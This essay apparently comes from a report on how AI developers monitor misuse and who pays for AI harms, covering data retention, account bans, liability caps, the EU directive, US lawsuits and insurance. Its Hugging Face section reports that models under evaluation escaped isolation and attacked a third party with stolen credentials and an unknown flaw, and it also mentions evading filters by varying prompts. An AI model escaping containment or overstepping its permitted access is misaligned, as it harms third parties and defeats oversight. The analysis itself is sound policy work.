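Many businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each request immediately after answering it. The developer can still scan requests one at a time, but it can't compare them later. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, and each may look unremarkable by itself.

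When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, including those on other companies' clouds, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A day later, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its own customers at the time.

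OpenAI saw a competitive opportunity and in August promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some rival models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. Anthropic then dropped its retention requirement less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

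The headline overstates what Anthropic did. Anthropic's current *Covered Models* rules keep 30 days as the default and exempt eligible businesses' internal work until the new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system is ready. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it sees misuse, and its real-time filters still apply.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
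| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the conversations are stored | Customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who gets the flags | Customer | Customer, while OpenAI gets the type and severity |
| Who can read flagged conversations | Customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic's staff required | Customer's staff, unless the customer chooses to share them |

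Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Many of them wanted their own staff to review the flags because they operate under rules about who may see legal or financial secrets, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customer review should work well when an employee misuses the model or a thief steals the company's key, because the company is a victim too. It would work badly if the company itself were the abuser, because the people reviewing the flags would be the ones being flagged. OpenAI can act on a flag without the customer's agreement, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake.

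Both companies mostly charge such customers by the token and kept doing so when they changed their privacy terms, so the form of payment can't explain the change. The size of the customers might explain it. Suppose a bank brings in $500,000 of profit a year and would leave rather than let the developer keep its data. If the developer is liable for 10 percent of the harm, it gains from insisting on storage only if that prevents more than $5 million of harm a year from that one customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, so it is paying for the monitoring to keep these customers.

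### Verified access

Developers can also check customers before giving them access to riskier capabilities. Security professionals whose defensive work triggers Claude's filters can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers the Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than Fable, is available only to approved partners. According to Axios, the previous version's partners worked in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic says it is considering ways to open Fable to more defensive security and biology research, but it hasn't published the eligibility rules.

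Verifying customers is the part of monitoring that can most easily pay for itself. A biologist whose requests Fable's filters keep sending to a weaker model may buy much more once approved, which earns more for a developer paid by the token. Verification also reduces false positives, because the developer no longer has to guess from a question about toxins whether the person asking has a laboratory.

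A demanding application process can also keep out abusers. Hua and Spier show that a non-refundable fee helps if the platform also audits. If the developer in the example collected its $1,000 in advance and kept it after a ban, an abuser would risk $1,000 for a chance at access worth $5,000. The fee would deter abusers only if the developer caught more than 80 percent of them. It would not deter abusers who paid with stolen cards, so the developer would still have to check identities.

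### What developers report

Anthropic's account bans have risen quickly. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to a copy of its figures in No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million. One reseller can open thousands of accounts, so bans can rise eightfold without an eightfold rise in the number of people misusing Claude or in Anthropic's strictness. The total also includes accounts banned for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

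Detailed investigations are far fewer. Anthropic analysed the techniques of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these accounts because it had enough information about them. Its September 2026 threat report covers selected cases of hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, weapons development and illicit copying of its models. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

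On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but the employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

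Bans like these probably cost OpenAI almost no revenue, since 50 accounts at $20 a month would bring in $1,000 a month. Investigation is the expensive part, because many of these operators' requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives translating text, modifying code and building a website as examples of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For this kind of misuse, the number of investigators a developer employs probably matters more than how its customers pay.

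No AI developer appears to publish what it spends on monitoring. The closest figure is for filters that block individual requests. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models. If computing takes half of a developer's token revenue, such filters would take about 2.5 percent of revenue, not including investigators' pay.

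Error rates are almost as scarce. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 banned users appealed to Anthropic and 42,000 won. The winners made up 11 percent of appeals, up from about 3 percent in the previous half-year, but only 0.4 percent of bans. As an estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken, 11 percent is too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and 0.4 percent is too low because some innocent users never do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online services to report how accurate their automated moderation is, but Anthropic's reports under the Act cover only parts of Claude.ai and leave out the API. Appeal figures also don't measure how many abusers the company missed.

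Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by how customers paid, or say how many of the banned customers paid nothing. Its figures therefore can't show whether Anthropic takes longer to remove an abuser who buys millions of tokens than one on a flat plan.

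## Liability and insurance: who pays for harm

When monitoring misses an abuser or an agent makes a costly mistake, a seller paid by outcome bears a little of the loss by giving up its fee. Contracts, courts and insurers determine who pays for the rest.

Consider again the online shop that pays $10 for each correct merge of two customer records. Its agent can cause three kinds of loss:

| Loss | Example | Effect of the outcome fee | Who bears the rest |
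| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed task | The merge fails and staff redo it for $15 | The shop doesn't owe $10 | The shop |
| Damage to the customer | The agent deletes order records that cost $50,000 to rebuild | The shop doesn't owe $10 | The shop, beyond what the contract lets it recover |
| Third-party harm | The agent reveals a shopper's address to a stalker | The shop may still owe $10, because the merge looks correct | The shopper, unless a court makes someone pay |

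### What contracts cover

Standard contracts limit how much customers can recover. In their 2025 versions, Salesforce's main subscription agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms both capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's consumer terms set the cap at 12 months of payments or $100, whichever was greater, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

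With outcome fees, such a cap means that the worse an agent performs, the less its seller can owe. Suppose a support agent receives 25,000 requests a year and resolves 80 percent of them at $2 each. The customer pays $40,000 and, if the agent then does $1 million of damage, can recover at most 4 percent of it. If the agent had resolved only 20 percent of the requests, the customer would have paid $10,000 and could recover at most 1 percent. Large customers can negotiate higher caps, and courts in many US states won't enforce a cap after gross negligence or fraud.

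Contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that the models' output infringes a copyright. That promise would cover a novelist's copyright suit, but not a suit by the shopper in the table. Customers in turn promise to cover the developer for some claims that arise from how they use the model. The shopper signed neither contract, so the cap doesn't limit what she can claim, but if she wins against the developer, an indemnity can require the shop to reimburse the developer.

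A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. A second model law from the institute (2026) relies on product liability and would void business contracts that pass a developer's liability to others, to protect small companies.

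Tsoy's model, described earlier, suggests that a ban would mostly raise the price if customers understand the risk. It would have more effect where customers sign without understanding it, which is probably common among the small companies the Institute has in mind.

### Whether payment by results changes legal duties

An outcome fee determines when the customer has to pay, but it doesn't by itself guarantee the result. American lawyers who take a share of their client's winnings owe the same duty of care as lawyers who charge by the hour, and losing a case isn't a breach of contract. But if the seller of an AI agent also guarantees a resolution rate, falling short is a breach, and the customer can claim damages up to the contract's liability cap.

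Payment does affect a few legal questions indirectly. American courts have long treated payment by the job as one sign that a worker is an independent contractor. An employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes but not for a contractor's, so a shop could argue that a vendor paid per merge was a contractor and liable for its own errors. But courts give more weight to who controlled the work, so a shop that set the agent's permissions would have a weaker argument.

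Sharing profits is riskier for the developer. In most US states, the law presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner in it, and partners are personally liable for the business's debts. The presumption doesn't apply when the share is payment for services or is a share of sales, so the drug royalties that OpenAI has discussed probably wouldn't make it a partner.

A developer that owns shares in a customer normally risks only what those shares are worth. In the earlier example of a risky project that left $15 million of losses unpaid, a developer with a 20 percent stake could lose that stake but would owe none of the $15 million. It could still be liable for what its own staff did. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company is directly liable for pollution if it ran the polluting plant itself. By analogy, a developer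 whose engineers ran a customer's agents carelessly would face a greater risk of liability than one that only held shares.

A 2025 Senate bill bases duties on who operates the AI system. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone, including a developer, who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party. A developer that runs an agent for a customer would seem to qualify whether it charged by the token or by the result. Mondaq's legal commentary *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains that such a bill would treat AI systems as products under traditional liability law.

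### Firms that cannot pay

Even a perfect liability rule fails if the company can't pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any harm greater than its assets as if it were equal to them. As a result, it takes too little care, takes on too much risky activity and has little reason to buy insurance.

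Suppose a vendor with $10 million in assets sells agents that have a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. A safety measure costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance, which is worth doing because it avoids $500,000 of expected harm a year. But the vendor can lose only its $10 million, so the measure reduces its own expected losses by only $50,000 a year. Under strict liability, a firm would need at least $60 million in assets for the measure to pay for itself.

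Shavell found that negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can work better here. If a court would regard the measure as reasonable care, adopting it removes the firm's liability instead of halving it. A firm with $30 million would then adopt the measure to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything, but the vendor with $10 million still would not.

Outcome fees don't solve this problem, since a bankrupt vendor can't refund much either. It matters more whether victims can collect from the developer behind the vendor. Suppose a court finds the vendor 70 percent responsible for $100 million of harm and the developer 30 percent, but the vendor can pay only $10 million. If each owes only its own share, victims collect $10 million from the vendor and $30 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the remaining $90 million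 from the developer. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, recommends joint and several liability for AI harms, together with limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities.

Developers would then have a reason to check which vendors can pay for the harm they cause, and perhaps to charge poorer vendors more or require them to carry insurance. But a promising start-up with few assets might then not get access to the best models.

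### When a fine matches the damage

Harm also goes unpaid when nobody detects it. The theorem by Xu and colleagues mentioned in the section on the simple model gives the fine that would make up for this:

chance of detection × fine = damage per defect

The chance of detection is the share of work audited multiplied by the share of defects an audit catches. If auditors check 20 percent of merges and catch 80 percent of the bad ones they check, the chance is 16 percent. The fine for an employee who approves a wrong merge that does $40 of damage should then be $250, which is $40 divided by 0.16.

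The fine works only if the employer can collect it, which is Shavell's problem again. If the employer can collect only $100, the expected fine falls from $40 to $16. The proof also assumes a fixed chance of detection and an employee who doesn't mind risk, since one who did mind it would check too much to avoid a rare $250 fine. Xu and colleagues' own contract pays a bonus for verified work, and they acknowledge that the fine alone may give the wrong incentive if the bonus varies with the amount of checking.

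A buyer could use the same arithmetic to set the deductions from a developer's fee discussed in earlier sections.

American courts can partly make up for low detection by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation, though only for especially bad conduct. If victims trace only one harm in ten to the developer, each successful claim must cost it ten times the damage for it to pay for all the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which allows a total of about ten times. If victims traced harm less often than that, the developer would still pay for only part of it.

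### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product and imposes liability without proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a victim could sue both an application vendor and the developer whose model it uses.

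The Directive deals with two of the obstacles described above. Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, so the usual caps don't apply. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can make the same presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

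How the company charges makes no difference, because the Directive covers products supplied in the course of business whether or not anyone pays for them. The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but it expressly includes software provided as a service, so a developer's argument that an outcome contract sells a service would look weak.

The Directive's main limitation is that it covers only some kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They can't claim for property or data used only for professional purposes, and companies can't claim at all. The shop in the table would therefore get nothing for its deleted records. The shopper could claim if the stalker injured her, but not for a privacy breach alone. It is also unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot,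 because the Directive covers software but not information as such.

### Cases in US courts

The US has no comparable law, and judges are applying older rules. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide following his use of a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let claims proceed against Google as an alleged supplier of components. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

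*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor's responsibility for decisions its customers delegate to it. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs, alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The court's reasoning depended on what Workday did, not on how employers paid for it. If other courts agree, a vendor whose AI agent makes decisions for customers could owe duties to the people affected, however the vendor is paid.

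States have also begun to sue. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on claims including negligence and strict liability, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

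### The Hugging Face break-in

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns an attack by AI agents. In July, experimental OpenAI models were being tested for hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and got into five customer datasets.

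The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. The company says it has since published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions.

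The agents were in an evaluation, so no customer was paying for their work, and a different price per token or a fee for results would not have changed what OpenAI earned from those runs. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which can arise under any pricing model.

California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate because nobody bought the agents' work. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its unfair competition law, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing. Penalties would total $400,000 for 80 violations, or $5 billion if the court instead counted a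 million misled Californians. Neither sum is based on the damage to Hugging Face, which would need its own claim to recover its losses.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 of the more than 80 incidents, or about a third. If a regulator learned only of those, a fine would have to be about three times the damage to satisfy Xu and colleagues' condition.

### Proposed US rules

The draft SAFE AI Act would address such cases directly by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The liability rule seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in better than a case in which a criminal deliberately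 uses a model to attack a hospital.

As of December 4, the Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Other proposals are narrower. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

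### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance can solve Shavell's problem if vendors have to buy it and insurers charge less to firms that take precautions. The vendor in the example has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm, so full cover would cost at least $1 million a year. Without insurance, the vendor expects to lose only $100,000 a year, so it won't buy full cover unless the law or a customer requires it. If it must buy cover, and the insurer halves the premium for firms that adopt the safety measure, the vendor can spend $300,000 on the measure and save $500,000 on its premium. If the insurer can't tell which firms have adopted the measure and charges them all the same, the vendor saves nothing by adopting it and has even less reason to be careful than it did without insurance.

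The AI insurance policies available by early 2026 covered different risks. The reinsurer Munich Re had for years backed sellers' guarantees of their AI's performance, which mainly insures failed tasks. In 2025, Armilla began covering claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected, through policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits for problems such as data leaks and harmful actions.

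Ordinary business insurers, by contrast, were moving away from covering AI. From January 2026, US insurers could use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers can absorb the loss from a factory fire because other factories are unlikely to burn at the same time, but they worry that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

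Developers had little insurance compared with the claims they might face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

Armilla and AIUC test or audit systems before insuring them, so safety tests can affect whether a company gets cover. It is harder to establish how much a better result lowers the premium, because insurers rarely publish their prices. The toll in Chen's model, described in the section on autonomy, would link price more closely to safety by charging for each risky action an agent takes. Under either method, insurers want to reduce claims, so they have no financial reason to reward a precaution against harm that victims would never trace to the agent.

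Good records might help companies with both insurers and courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. But records can also supply the evidence victims need, so a developer that has taken too few precautions may prefer not to keep them.

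### Whether liability slows useful products

The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is its reply to the objection it considers strongest, that strict liability would reduce innovation. It also expects strict liability to make companies work out what would make their systems safe, whereas a rule that requires the state to prove fault encourages them to focus on meeting formal requirements.

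The reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits of their products. Suppose an AI tool brings $10 million of benefits a year and does $3 million of harm, and the developer earns $2 million from it after computing costs. Full liability would turn that into a $1 million loss, and the developer might withdraw the tool even though its benefits exceed its harm by $7 million. The developer could raise its price if its customers receive most of the benefit, but competitors may prevent that, and people who benefit without buying the tool pay nothing. A developer with an outcome fee or revenue share worth 40 percent of the benefits, or $4 million, could pay for the harm and still profit.

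The simulation by Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how much useful work liability might discourage. They took work that thrifty supervisors had already produced and calculated how much of it an employee would deliver under two contracts. Under token billing with no fines, the employee delivered all of it, which came to 38.3 correct results and 61.3 defective ones a week. With fines for defects and a bonus for correct work, the employee delivered 19.4 correct results and 2.9 defective ones a week. The second contract therefore stopped 95 percent of the defects and about half of the good work. If all correct results were equally valuable, that would be a good trade as long as the damage from a defect exceeded about a third of the value of a correct result.

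The losses in the simulation arose because the employee could not be sure which work was correct and held back some that was. The researchers assumed a level of accuracy for the employee's information, and when they raised it, the employee released more of the correct work. Better testing would therefore reduce the losses caused by liability as well as the number of accidents.

Some lawmakers would rather limit liability in exchange for disclosure. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models' specifications were, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Disclosure might help customers choose safer products. But a developer that met the conditions would have less reason to avoid harming people who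 aren't its customers, and neither token prices nor outcome fees would replace that incentive.
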